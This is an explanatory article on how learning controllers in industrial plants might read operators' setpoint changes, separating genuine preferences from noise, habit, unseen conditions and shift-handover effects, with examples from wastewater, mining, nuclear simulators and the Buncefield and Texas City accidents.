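# Telling an operator's real preferences from noise, habit and shift differences in corrections to plant controllers

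## What can an operator's correction mean?

Industrial plants such as refineries, power stations and sewage works run largely under automatic control, while operators supervise from a control room. When operators disagree with what a controller is doing, they can change its target, narrow the limits within which it may act, or switch it off and run the equipment by hand. Any such change is a *correction*. Some newer controllers learn from data and could use corrections as evidence of what the plant should aim for, since operators often know things about their plant that its designers never wrote down. But operators also change settings out of routine, from personal style, by mistake, or because a sensor reading jumped, and all these changes can look exactly alike in the plant's records.

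### How a control room works

A plant's automation consists of control loops. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency, describes a loop as a sensor that measures a physical property, a controller that uses the measurement and a target to work out a response, and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, that carries the response out. The target, such as a temperature or an oxygen level, is called the *setpoint*. Loops often nest, with one supplying another's setpoint, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Operators follow the process on screens, where they can also change setpoints and other controller parameters. They may also set limits on automatic commands, such as a minimum blower speed. In automatic mode the controller moves the actuator in response to measurements, while in manual mode a human has complete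 control.

Plants that run day and night need several crews working in shifts. At the *handover*, one shift passes control and information to the next. In many plants the crews rotate between day and night work, which helps anyone studying corrections. If one crew worked only nights, nobody could separate that crew's way of running the plant from what the plant needs at night.

Many of the clearest examples come from wastewater treatment. Blowers force air into tanks of sewage, where bacteria use the oxygen to break down pollutants. This aeration step uses more than half of a plant's electricity, according to *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026). Too little air can cause the plant to breach a discharge limit, while too much mainly wastes power. At the French plants they studied, conventional automation used fixed thresholds plus a precautionary margin. The thresholds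 were set when the plant was commissioned and rarely changed.

A learning controller can either choose setpoints for existing control loops or drive the equipment directly, a distinction made in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling systems. The French wastewater system uses electricity prices and a forecast of the incoming pollution load to optimise setpoints, which it sends to the plant's existing automation. Abitbol and colleagues found that full-time use cut electricity consumption by 5.4%. Managers could withdraw the system's authorisation to run, and the plant data separated these deliberate deactivations from technical failures such as lost connections. This separation is essential for a learner, which should treat only the deliberate deactivations as corrections.

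Other systems can only advise. In *Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin for Wastewater Operations*, Johnson, Yang and colleagues describe a program of this kind on trial at four American plants. It recommends oxygen setpoints twice a day at Agua Nueva and chemical doses at Durham, where staff accept or reject each recommendation and type the values into the plant's control software. According to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, commercial products now work similarly, and operators can decline any suggestion on aeration or dosing.

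### What the log contains

Control software records what operators do. In VTScada, each entry holds the operator's name, the workstation, the time, the tag (the label of the changed signal), the plant area, the current value and the new value. The operator journal that AVEVA documents for another control system covers newly entered values, status changes and alarm acknowledgements. Neither description mentions a field for the operator's reason.

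Some systems do leave room for reasons. Software from GE has a change-approval log with space for an 80-character comment from the person making the change and another from the person verifying it, but the log covers only points for which the plant requires validation. Reasons may also appear in a shift diary, such as the one shown in GE's *Access the Operator Log*, which has written entries and handover items that staff can mark open or closed. An analyst then has to match free text to setpoint changes, but *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide to pitfalls in plant data, recommends reading shift logs and maintenance records alongside the measurements.

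The name logged with a correction may not be that of the operator who made it. Many control systems run continuously, and NIST notes that operators "remain logged onto the system at all times", so an entry may name someone who logged in last week. NIST's guide also allows for shared accounts, with physical security and extra auditing to compensate. The duty roster usually shows which crew was at work, but not which member moved the setpoint, so much of the analysis can go no further than the crew.

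Where staff enter recommendations by hand, as at Durham, an ordinary log would contain an operator's entry whether they had followed the advice or overruled it. Unless the plant stores the recommended value with the entry, nobody can tell afterwards which entries were corrections.

A correction can also depend on the state of the plant at the time. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) uses two years of data from the full-scale Avedøre plant, with 43% of the values missing and gaps of 1 to 20 minutes between samples. Its example of an operator's task is to compare two aeration plans before the next shift and judge how ammonia and oxygen will develop over the following 12 to 36 hours. An operator who makes a correction after such a comparison is responding to a forecast, so the readings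 at that moment may look ordinary.

Even complete readings can mislead, because operators act on the quantities that the log records. Siang and colleagues retell a case from distillation, where more reflux (condensed liquid going back into the column) makes the product purer. Plant data showed the opposite relation, because both the controller and the operators raised the reflux whenever purity fell. The same problem can arise in an aeration tank. If crews add air when ammonia rises, the log will show high oxygen setpoints alongside high ammonia readings, and a careless analyst would conclude that the air did harm.

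Numbers alone can reveal little about why an operator made a change, as Bainbridge (1974) recognized in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*. Experienced operators and students ran a simulated steelworks, dividing electricity among five furnaces. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, too few for the displayed values to explain the decisions, so Bainbridge asked them to think aloud. The recordings explained actions that otherwise looked wrong. For example, an operator might predict that a furnace's next stage would require a power change, then make the change when that stage began, even though another furnace had since made it unnecessary. He had the right goal but acted on an outdated forecast. Bainbridge did not treat the spoken record as complete or fully reliable, but a log of old and new values would not have included the forecast.

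### Seven possible sources

A single correction has at least seven possible causes. An *objective* here means what a person is trying to achieve, written as a quantity to minimize. A *habit* is an adjustment that someone keeps making because they made it before, even after the reason for it has gone.

| Source | What happens | A sign in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Shared plant objective | The crews want a different balance from the one the controller strikes | Crews that have not conferred make the same change in the same conditions |
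| Personal preference | One operator likes more margin than colleagues do | The difference stays with the person across hours, seasons and crewmates |
| Unseen plant condition | The operator knows something for which the controller has no input | Corrections start and stop with a lab result, an inspection or a repair |
| Habit | The operator repeats an old adjustment | The adjustment keeps its size after its original reason has ended |
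| Reaction to measurement noise | A stray reading prompts a change | The change follows one extreme reading that the next readings do not bear out |
| Slip | The operator hits the wrong tag or misplaces a decimal point | The operator reverses it within minutes, or the value is absurd |
| Handover effect | The new crew lacks information, or restores its own usual settings | Corrections bunch just after the shift change, whatever the plant's state |

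Each sign only makes an explanation more or less likely. A shared objective and an unseen condition are probably the hardest pair to tell apart over a short period, because both lead every crew to make corrections in the same direction. They become easier to distinguish over time because an objective usually outlasts a condition. A controller that treated a two-week problem as a lasting preference would keep supplying extra air for months. A habit shared by the whole plant, perhaps learned from the same trainer, also produces agreement between crews, and like an objective it persists.

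Unseen conditions deserve particular attention because plant staff can learn about them in many ways. *Troubleshooting Activated Sludge Performance through Microscopic Observations* mentions laboratory ammonia results, hand-held oxygen meters and routine microscopy of the sludge, which gives early warning of trouble with settling. Suppose a hand-held meter shows that the fixed sensor reads 0.4 mg/L too high. A sensible operator raises the setpoint by 0.4 mg/L to compensate. A learner that saw only the new setpoint would infer that the operator prefers more oxygen, when the operator wanted the same oxygen level that the old setpoint was meant to maintain. Siang and colleagues see such cases as an opportunity, because watching how operators step in when a product is off specification can reveal important variables that the control scheme lacks.

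The seven sources also overlap, and some corrections fit none of them neatly. Bainbridge's operator with the outdated forecast made no slip of the hand, and he was the one who lacked information. Other corrections may have two causes, as when a crew adds air because of a real settling problem but chooses the amount out of personal caution.

### Level, pattern and occasion

Another way to sort the variation is by who differs and when, rather than why. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, proposed such a division for professional judgement in general. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony defined noise as unwanted variability in professional judgements, as when two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses. Noise in this sense differs from measurement noise in a sensor.

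*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) tabulates definitions that can be applied to the control room. *Level noise* is variation in the average level of different people's judgements, such as crew A always running more oxygen than crew C. The *operator offset* is the stable amount by which one operator's or crew's settings differ from the plant's average. *Pattern noise* is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases. Its stable part recurs, as when crew B adds more air than the others whenever it rains, but not otherwise. Its passing part, *occasion noise*, comes from transient effects such as fatigue or workload. An example is one crew choosing differently on two days when the plant was in the same state.

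The components add as squares, like variances. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the scheme to radiation oncology, gives the relation

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²,

and splitting the pattern term into its two parts gives

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise².

With level noise of 0.3 mg/L and pattern noise of 0.4 mg/L, the total noise would be 0.5 mg/L, not 0.7. Bias is the average error common to everyone, and the mean squared error is bias² + noise². But the average correction measures the operators' bias only if the controller was right, and it measures the controller's error if the operators were right.

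Evidence from medicine shows that people disagree with their own earlier judgments as well as with each other. Dlugos and colleagues report a survey in which surgeons judged the same 19 test cases on separate occasions. Between 20% and 29% of the answers changed for 8 of the cases, and more than 40% changed for one. Agreement between surgeons exceeded 90% in only 5 of the 19. A survey like this can isolate occasion noise because it can present an identical case twice. A plant hardly ever returns to an identical state, so an operator's change of mind can be mistaken for a response to some small difference in conditions.

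The division also does not settle what a correction means. A crew's stable offset might reflect a preference, a habit or better knowledge of the plant. Measured occasion noise includes slips and reactions to stray readings, but also sensible responses to conditions that nobody recorded.

### A running example

In an invented plant, a learning controller recommends a dissolved oxygen setpoint of 1.5 mg/L for one aeration tank. Four crews, A to D, each correct the recommendation ten times. Within each crew, the corrections have a standard deviation of 0.3 mg/L.

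| Crew | Average correction (mg/L) | Resulting setpoint (mg/L) | Difference from the four-crew average (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | 2.1 | +0.2 |
| B | +0.5 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| C | +0.1 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| D | +0.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

The learner describes objectives by means of *features*, the measurable things that an objective may weigh. It has two: energy use, and ammonia margin, which is the distance between the ammonia in the discharged water and the legal limit. An objective is then a pair of weights,

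cost = *w*₁ × energy use − *w*₂ × ammonia margin,

and more air raises both energy use and margin. Faced with a deliberate upward correction, the learner has one explanation available, that the crew puts more weight on ammonia margin than the controller does.

The controller does not account for sludge settling. After aeration, the bacteria have to sink to the bottom of a settling tank so that clean water can flow off the top. If thread-like bacteria take over, the sludge swells and will not sink, which operators call bulking. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Energy saving control strategies for Haliscomenobacter hydrossis filamentous sludge bulking*, observed serious bulking at 0.5 mg/L of dissolved oxygen. That is well below 1.5 mg/L, but a crew that has lived through bulking may want more margin. Too much air can also cause poor settling and foaming, according to Lawrence Berkeley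 National Laboratory's *Optimize Dissolved Oxygen* (2023). Settling is therefore a reason to prefer a middle range, which no choice of the two weights expresses directly. Mantrao (2026), in *Strengthening DO-Based Aeration Control in BNR Systems*, also names process stability and greenhouse gas emissions, alongside compliance and cost, as concerns in aeration.

All four crews' averages are positive, with an overall mean of +0.4. That might reflect a shared wish for ammonia margin, a shared worry about settling, a sensor that reads high, or a plant-wide habit. Crews A and C differ by 0.5, which may be due to temperament or to A happening to be on duty when the sludge was settling badly. With a spread of 0.3 within each crew, a single correction of +0.3 would be unremarkable from any of them. The table also omits the hour, the weather and the settling tests, so the 0.3 mixes stable responses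 to particular conditions with day-to-day variation. We would need statistical estimation to tell how much of the gap between crews is stable, and evidence from real plants to tell whether crews there differ on anything like this scale.

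## Do operators of the same plant run it differently?

Records from working plants show that operators and crews differ, often by a statistically significant amount, but there is little direct evidence about their corrections. Analysts rarely examine the manual interventions in plant logs, as Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out in *Managing the unexpected* (2025). Most studies instead compare process conditions, energy use or success in emergencies, so they do not show directly whether the 0.5 mg/L gap between two crews in the running example would be unusual.

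### Evidence from mineral plants

The closest studies come from mineral processing, where plants grind ore and separate the valuable mineral from the waste. In *Comparison of operator performance in a mineral processing plant*, Pietilä and Haavisto (2010) grouped data on one plant's key process variables by the operator on duty. They found statistically significant differences between the groups in most of the variables, meaning differences that chance alone would seldom produce. They interpreted these as differences in control strategy and skill.

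They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which works on ranks instead of raw values. The analyst pools all the readings, ranks them from lowest to highest, and averages the ranks within each group. If the operators ran the plant alike, every group's average rank should lie near the middle. The test statistic measures how far the averages stray from it:

H = 12 / [*N*(*N* + 1)] × Σ *nᵢ* (*R̄ᵢ* − (*N* + 1)/2)²,

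where *N* is the total number of readings, *nᵢ* the number in group *i*, and *R̄ᵢ* that group's average rank. The highest reading gets the top rank however extreme it is, so a single wild value cannot dominate the result. Suppose three of the invented plant's crews each chose four oxygen setpoints:

| Crew | Setpoints (mg/L) | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 | 7, 9, 10, 12 | 9.5 |
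| C | 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3.25 |
| D | 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3 | 2, 6, 8, 11 | 6.75 |

The middle rank is 6.5 and H is about 6.0. If the crews were alike, a value this large would occur slightly less than 5% of the time, so by the usual convention the difference is significant. The test does not show which crews differ, so Pietilä and Haavisto followed it with comparisons between pairs of operators.

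The calculation treats each reading as independent evidence, but plant readings are seldom independent. If an operator enters a setpoint at 22:00 and it stands until 02:00, a log that samples every minute will record it 240 times. If the log held ten nearly identical copies of each setpoint in the table, H would rise to about 65, and the result would look overwhelming even though nobody had made another decision. It is safer to average the readings over each shift and count the shift as one observation.

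Haavisto and Remes (2010), in *Data-based skill evaluation of human operators in process industry*, also worked with mineral-plant data, and compared how five groups of operators controlled the same process. They found that the operators' performance varied notably, although all of them had at least some experience of the process. To compare the groups, they clustered the data and drew a self-organizing map, a flat grid in which each cell stands for a typical plant state and neighbouring cells stand for similar states. An analyst can see where on the map each group's shifts fall.

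Sorting the data by plant state lets an analyst compare crews under similar conditions, which a test on pooled readings does not do. But operators help create the states they work in. A crew that prefers high oxygen will spend its shifts in high-oxygen states, and an analyst who compares crews only within each state will miss that preference.

Some differences may arise because operators look at different information. Li, McKee and colleagues (2011) observed and interviewed operators at two kinds of Australian mineral plant for *The control room operator*. Control was typically passive, and operators mistrusted or ignored alarms and rejected or did not fully understand much of the technology. Li and colleagues blamed poorly designed displays, weak training, poor handovers and badly divided tasks. *Operator Decision Making in the Minerals Industry* (Horberry, Cooke and colleagues, 2011) reports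 work from the same project, in which researchers watched 20 operators for about 100 hours at a copper plant and a gold plant. The operators' experience ranged from a few months to 30 years. Only six used trend graphs to follow the grinding mill's performance over time, and the others said they seldom used the graphs or did not know how.

Two operators who want the same thing from the mill can still choose different settings, perhaps persistently, because one sees a slow drift on a graph and acts early while the other reacts to an alarm. A correction may therefore reflect how an operator monitors the plant rather than what they want from it. Horberry and colleagues also noticed that the plants' metallurgists had their own views on what the control strategies should be, so the operators did not necessarily run the plants as the metallurgists would have.

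### Why comparing averages is not enough

Two operators' averages will nearly always differ somewhat. In *Statistical Methods for Evaluating the Effect of Operators on Energy Efficiency* (2014), Oskouei and Awuah-Offei cautioned against reading much into such differences between operators of digging machines. Energy data from these machines vary widely and are often lopsided, with a long tail of unusual values. Earlier mining studies had often applied standard tests without checking whether the data suited them.

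The ordinary t-test compares the averages of two groups and assumes that both have roughly bell-shaped data with the same spread. Comparing every pair among five operators takes ten tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Oskouei and Awuah-Offei's own case was a dragline, an excavator that pulls a large bucket across the ground on cables. Thirteen people operated it over a month, and five of them worked enough hours to compare. The spread of energy efficiency differed between these five, so they used Welch's analysis of variance, which tolerates unequal spreads, and checked the result with a Kruskal–Wallis test. Energy efficiency differed between the operators in both tests (*p* < 0.0001). Conditions were steadier than most control-room studies can manage. The dragline stayed in one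 pit and dug essentially the same material throughout, so the ground is unlikely to explain the differences.

In *A Method for Data-Driven Evaluation of Operator Impact on Energy Efficiency*, the same two researchers used regression to compare pairs of dragline operators and look for the actions behind such a difference. The most likely causes were the height at which operators dumped the load and the positions at which the bucket engaged and left the ground. Payload was among the least likely. For hydraulic shovels, however, Aluko and Awuah-Offei (2025) found in *Using Telemetry to Assess Operator Effects on Hydraulic Shovel Energy Efficiency* that payload was the main factor. They estimated that raising the least efficient operator's payload to that of the most proficient would improve energy efficiency by 11%.

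The statistical problems in studying shovel operators also arise in a control room, where they are worse. A shovel responds within seconds and one person does all the work, but a settling tank may take days to respond to a change in aeration, and by then several crews have been in charge of it.

### Crews facing the same event

A simulator can give every crew the same plant in the same condition. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the best-known comparison of this kind. HRA is human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at safety tasks. In the study, real operating crews handled licensed-plant emergencies in a full-scale control-room simulator at Halden, Norway.

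In one pair of scenarios, a tube broke inside a steam generator, the vessel in which hot water from the reactor boils clean water to drive the turbine. The crews had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it within a time limit. In the basic version, 13 of 14 crews managed this, four of them with less than two minutes to spare. In the harder version, a steam pipe also broke and the usual radiation readings were missing. Seven of the 14 crews missed the limit, though all of them eventually isolated the right generator.

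The crews' methods varied as well as their results. NRC traces part of the variation to early actions that put the simulated plant into different states, so that crews later saw different information at different times. For instance, while cooling the reactor, four of the 14 crews released steam so fast that they triggered an automatic protection system, and three of these did not immediately recognize what had happened. The rest came from differences in how the crews divided tasks, shared information and reached decisions. Written procedures did not remove the variation, because they did not cover the scenarios in enough detail and operators had to make their own judgements.

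The first of these mechanisms also occurs in real plants, over days instead of minutes. If one crew lets the sludge age or lets the tank run low on oxygen, the next crew has to run the plant in that condition. Even crews that start with identical conditions will not keep them for long.

In *Individual Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, Joe and Boring (2014) argue against treating the variation between crews as random. They think analysts could partly explain it if they knew more about the people and their teams. They review evidence that includes a laboratory study by Lauriola, Levin and Hart, in which some people were consistently more willing than others to take risks when the odds were unclear. A stable attitude to risk like this would count as a personal preference.

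Joe and Boring also describe research in which crews that followed procedures word for word were faster on simple tasks and slower on complex ones. Crews from places with looser rules showed the reverse. Averaging over both kinds of task could make the two groups look identical. This is pattern noise, which a single offset per operator would not capture.

*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024), a review that draws partly on data from 1984, reports that response times in simulators vary by about a factor of ten between crews. None of these simulator findings transfers directly to routine corrections, since most concern emergencies. The Halden counts also include each crew only once per task, so they show that crews differed on the day but can't separate a crew's stable style from variation between occasions.

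### When the schedule looks like style

Outside a simulator, nobody assigns operating conditions to crews at random. In one example in *Data-Driven Control Insights*, Cox (2023) uses analytics software to calculate how much of the time each of three crews ran each of 21 controllers in manual. Cox is an engineer at Seeq, which sells the software, and his article gives worked examples without statistical tests.

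Crew 3 stood out for keeping a controller called PC117 in manual between 15% and 50% of the time. Asking the crew revealed that PC117 always oscillated after a particular equipment procedure, which the plant scheduled only on Crew 3's shift. Without that explanation, the crew's use of manual could easily be mistaken for a dislike of automation. The remedy was for the control engineer to deal with the oscillation.

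The same crew also ran TC109, a new controller meant to steady product quality, in automatic less than half the time. The plant responded with more training. All three crews ran two other controllers in manual because the valves were the wrong size. The percentages alone could not have distinguished these explanations, and a learner that treated every switch to manual as a preference would have been wrong about at least PC117 and the two controllers with wrong-size valves.

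A comparison between crews is confounded when a condition affects the settings and is also more common for one crew than for another. The condition might be a maintenance job, the quality of the feed or the time of day. Shift rotation deals with the time of day, but not with a job that always goes to the same crew.

Summerbell, Barlow and Cullen (2016), in *Potential reduction of carbon emissions by performance improvement*, studied how much the carbon dioxide from fuel per tonne of clinker (the material ground to make cement) varied from day to day at a British cement plant. If the plant had always run as it did on its best 10% of days, those emissions would have been 10% lower and energy use 7% lower. Airflow and fuel type accounted for most of the variation. A crew that happened to work when the kiln was burning a high-emission fuel would therefore look worse than other crews through no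 fault of its own.

An analyst should therefore adjust for fuel if managers choose it. Airflow is harder to handle because the crew may control it, and adjusting for it could then remove part of the difference between crews that the analyst set out to measure. Someone who knows the plant has to decide which variables are conditions and which are the crew's choices, because no statistical program can determine that.

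The running example can show what adjustment does. Suppose the invented plant finds its old settling tests and sorts the ten corrections from crew A and the ten from crew C accordingly:

| Crew | Poor settling: average correction (mg/L) | Good settling: average correction (mg/L) | Overall average (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.7, from 8 corrections | +0.2, from 2 corrections | +0.6 |
| C | +0.5, from 2 corrections | 0.0, from 8 corrections | +0.1 |

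The overall gap between crews A and C is 0.5 mg/L, but within each settling condition A is only 0.2 mg/L higher. The remaining 0.3 mg/L arises because A made most of its corrections when the sludge was settling badly, and both crews add more air then.

The evidence for a difference weakens too. With a spread of 0.3 mg/L within each crew, the raw gap of 0.5 is about 3.7 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate. After accounting for settling, the gap of 0.2 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, which would not count as significant. Crew A may still be more cautious than crew C, but 20 corrections are too few to establish it.

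This adjustment works because each crew made corrections under both conditions. But with PC117, only Crew 3 worked after the procedure that caused the oscillation, so the log held no record of what the other crews would have done. More data of the same kind would not help, but the plant could move the procedure to another crew for a few weeks or ask the operators. In this case, asking them was enough.

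### Quiet shifts and busy shifts

How often operators adjust equipment also depends on how busy the facility is. In interviews at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, operators who tune accelerator equipment to improve the beam said they would expect to tune when an experimenter asked or an alarm went off. Otherwise they used their own discretion. One said that operators make many judgement calls and are "pickier with their tuning when things are slow", according to the *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023), a design guide for the laboratory's control software.

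That is one operator's remark, not a measurement, but the behavior it describes would distort what a learner infers. Suppose a crew always wants 1.9 mg/L of oxygen, and on four days the controller recommends 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5. On quiet shifts the crew corrects every gap, so the log shows four corrections averaging +0.25. On busy shifts it corrects only gaps of 0.3 or more, so the log shows two corrections averaging +0.35. A learner that counted corrections would infer that the crew cared more on quiet shifts, while one that averaged their sizes would infer that it cared more on busy shifts.

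The crew entered a setpoint of 1.9 every time they made a change, so the setpoint is a better guide to their preference than the size of the change. But the busy crew left the recommendations of 1.8 and 1.7 alone, and a learner that treated an unchanged recommendation as approved would underestimate how much oxygen the crew wanted. If nights are quieter than days, the effect of workload could also look like a difference between shifts.

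The frequency and size of a crew's adjustments can also diverge for other reasons. In another of Cox's cases, a plant's rules allowed operators to change a reactor's feed setpoint by at most 0.5 units and at most once an hour. Crew 2 mostly avoided large changes but often adjusted again before the hour was up. Ranking the crews by either measure alone would have given an incomplete picture of how they ran the reactor.

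### Skill, preference or circumstance

If its assumptions hold, a significant test result makes chance an unlikely explanation for a difference between operators. It does not show whether they differ in skill, preferences or the circumstances they faced. Researchers often call the difference skill, as both of the mineral-plant studies do. But measuring skill requires a standard of good performance, which depends on an objective. An operator who digs gently to spare the machine, for example, may score badly on energy efficiency. Amazu and colleagues had a simpler case because they gave all 92 participants, mostly engineering students, the same three faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They could score accuracy by how far each person's setting was from the middle of the range in the written procedure. In normal operation, where several settings may be acceptable, the same score would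 count a preference as an error.

Comparing crews on several outcomes at once can help separate differences in preference from differences in skill or information. Suppose that, under the same conditions, crew C uses less energy than crew A and also keeps a larger ammonia margin. A's result is worse under any positive weights on energy and margin, so A probably lacks some skill or information. If A instead uses more energy but keeps a larger margin than C, the two crews may weight energy and margin differently.

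Cox describes a distillation column that used the most steam during Crew 3's shifts. After talking to the other two crews, Crew 3 changed its maintenance work to reduce steam use. If a crew gives up a practice once it learns of a better one, the old practice probably did not reflect a preference.

A difference between operators that comes from inexperience should shrink as the newcomer learns, while a difference in taste need not. *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (2024) reports that operators of an X-ray laser, who improve its beam through series of small adjustments, need a year of basic training before they can work with minimal supervision, and develop expertise in harder problems over time. A crew's apparent taste may also belong to one person. At Fermilab a crew chief can decide how the crew carries out a task, according to Hill, Kovesdi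 and colleagues in the 2025 edition of the *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System*. If a chief moves to another crew and the unusual settings move too, that suggests the preference was the chief's.

All these comparisons depend on measuring the outcomes that matter. Crew A might use more energy than crew C and gain no ammonia margin, but its extra air might be preventing the sludge from bulking. An analyst with data on only energy and ammonia would miss that benefit and send crew A for retraining, even though it was the better-informed crew.

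## What happens to settings when the shift changes?

At a handover, the people in charge of a plant change within minutes, while slow conditions such as the state of the sludge stay much the same. If a setpoint jumps at that moment, the new crew is a more likely cause than a change in the plant. But the handover itself can also cause corrections, because the incoming crew may not know why the last one chose its settings.

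### What crews tell each other

In 1996 the psychologist Ronny Lardner reviewed the research on handover for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*, Wilkinson and Lardner quote his division of a shift changeover into three parts: outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange information, and incoming staff cross-check it as they take over. HSE's *Shift handover* guidance follows the same division.

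Information can go missing at any of these points. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* also warns of failures to carry information forward over successive shifts. The reason for a setting may reach the next crew but be lost at the following handover. Wilkinson and Lardner count a handover as high-risk if someone has overridden a safety system, maintenance is unfinished, or the incoming operator is inexperienced or has been away for a long time.

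For *Safe Communication at Shift Handover*, Adamson, Lardner and Miller (1995) observed 15 handovers at a large British oil refinery, which lasted between 1 and 11 minutes. All took place face to face, but none included every good practice on the researchers' list, and only one person took notes. Most logbooks were ruled desk diaries in which operators mainly recorded what had happened and wrote little about what should happen next. The next crew may therefore learn from the log that a setpoint was raised, but not when to lower it.

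The researchers saw no actual misunderstandings, although the operators had volunteered and knew that someone was watching. The refinery later introduced structured logbooks. All of them have headings for technical problems and outstanding work, but only some have headings for plant conditions or actions taken during the shift.

In *Effective Shift Handover*, Plocher, Yin and colleagues measured how much information ten pairs of operators lost at handover on a simulator at a South African refinery. In each pair, one operator dealt with a power or steam failure and shut down a distillation unit, then handed over to the other, who had to restart it. With the refinery's usual logbook, outgoing operators wrote down 57% of the items that experts expected. Incoming operators recalled 42% of the key items straight after the handover.

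A logbook with a built-in checklist raised these figures to 76% and 51%. Only the improvement in logging was statistically significant, and practice may explain part of it, since every pair used the ordinary logbook first. A shutdown also gives people more to remember than a quiet night does. But these operators had a median of 20 years' experience, and a small setpoint change on a quiet night may seem too minor to mention.

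### How the losses look in a log

Lost information can leave several patterns in a plant's records, and some of them look like preferences.

| What happens | What the log shows | What a learner might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary override outlives its reason | One change, then nothing for many shifts | Every later crew approves of the setting |
| A new crew undoes a setting because nobody passed on the reason | A reversal soon after the handover | The two crews want different things |
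| A new crew goes back to its usual value | A change towards that crew's own average | The plant's needs change with the shift |
| Each crew makes a round of checks at a fixed hour | A cluster of changes at the same time every day | The controller does worst at that hour |

An override left in place after its cause is fixed can mislead a learner for many shifts. Suppose crew A raises the oxygen setpoint from 2.1 to 2.5 mg/L because the sensor reads 0.4 mg/L too high. Two days later a technician recalibrates the sensor, but nobody lowers the setpoint, so the tank now gets 0.4 mg/L more oxygen than crew A wanted. If the plant works 12-hour shifts and the setting stands for another ten days, 20 shifts will appear to have accepted it, although only one crew made a decision. An analyst could catch the error by checking whether the setpoint changed when the maintenance record says the sensor was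 repaired.

When a crew reverses the previous shift's change, it is hard to tell whether the crew lacked information or was returning to its own style. If crew A adds air because of a bad settling test and crew C doesn't hear about it, C may cut the air back to its usual level. When A returns and raises it again, the log makes it look as if the crews disagree about the right setting. Comparing handovers where A wrote down the reason with those where it didn't would help. If C leaves the setting alone whenever it knows the reason, missing information probably caused the reversals. The comparison is imperfect because A may write more when the problem is worse, and C may then leave the setting alone because it can see the problem for itself.

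### Buncefield and Texas City

Two accidents in 2005 show how much information can be lost between crews. At Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, petrol overflowed from a storage tank and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The immediate causes were a stuck level gauge and a failed safety switch. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the underlying causes, the supervisors that night also seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. The regulators blamed this on poor handover procedures and overlapping computer displays.

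Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for a handover but knew they were not paid for it. Their form covered only one of the three pipelines, and it recorded the situation at the end of the shift instead of events during it. Wilkinson, who worked on the investigation, concluded that supervisors concentrated on what they thought the next shift would need and gave less thought to later ones. Mistaken beliefs about the pipelines and tanks had persisted through more than one handover before the accident.

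The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, but the defects log did not show the 14 failures, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck. The supervisors were responding to a fault that nobody had properly diagnosed, but anyone who saw only their actions might have taken them for a routine.

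Each of the eight supervisors at the same site used the tank alarms in their own way, and they sometimes let the fuel rise past the "high" alarm. A shortage of storage space sometimes pushed the level higher still, so these high levels were not purely a matter of taste.

At BP's Texas City refinery, a night crew began filling a distillation tower after maintenance, then stopped so that the day crew could complete the startup. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the operator who had filled the tower left about an hour early without recording which steps he had completed. The central logbook's only line about the work was "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." The day operator took this to mean that only the tower held liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. BP had no requirement for what crews should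 communicate at a handover.

The night crew left the valve at the bottom of the tower closed because the startup had stopped. In the morning the day operator opened it for about three minutes, then closed it again because he believed he had instructions not to send the product to storage, and because he had learned from experience to keep the level high to protect equipment downstream. The tower filled for more than three hours with little or no liquid leaving it, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. A record of valve positions would show almost the same setting on both shifts, so an analyst could easily miss that the two shifts had different reasons for it.

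Investigators studied these handovers because something had gone badly wrong, so we can learn from their findings how the reason for a setting gets lost, but not how often that happens on an ordinary night.

### Do 40% of incidents happen at handover?

Two articles on the same software vendor's website differ on what a widely repeated statistic about plant incidents covers. Walker (2026), in *How Digital Shift Logbooks Reduce Downtime & Miscommunication*, states that 40% of plant incidents occur during shift handover, which takes up less than 5% of operating time. Green (2026), in *Shift Handover Logbook and Safety Critical Knowledge Transfer*, applies nearly the same figures to startup, shutdown and shift change combined.

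Yokogawa's *Shift-Handover*, an article from another vendor, traces the numbers to one unnamed oil company and a 2009 safety conference held by NPRA, an American refiners' association. In this version, startup, shutdown and "changeover" periods together take up less than 5% of operations staff time but account for 40% of incidents. EHS Today's *Why Poor Shift Handover Can Lead to Serious Oil & Gas Incidents* repeats this version. "Changeover" could mean a change of shift or a switch of equipment from one product to another.

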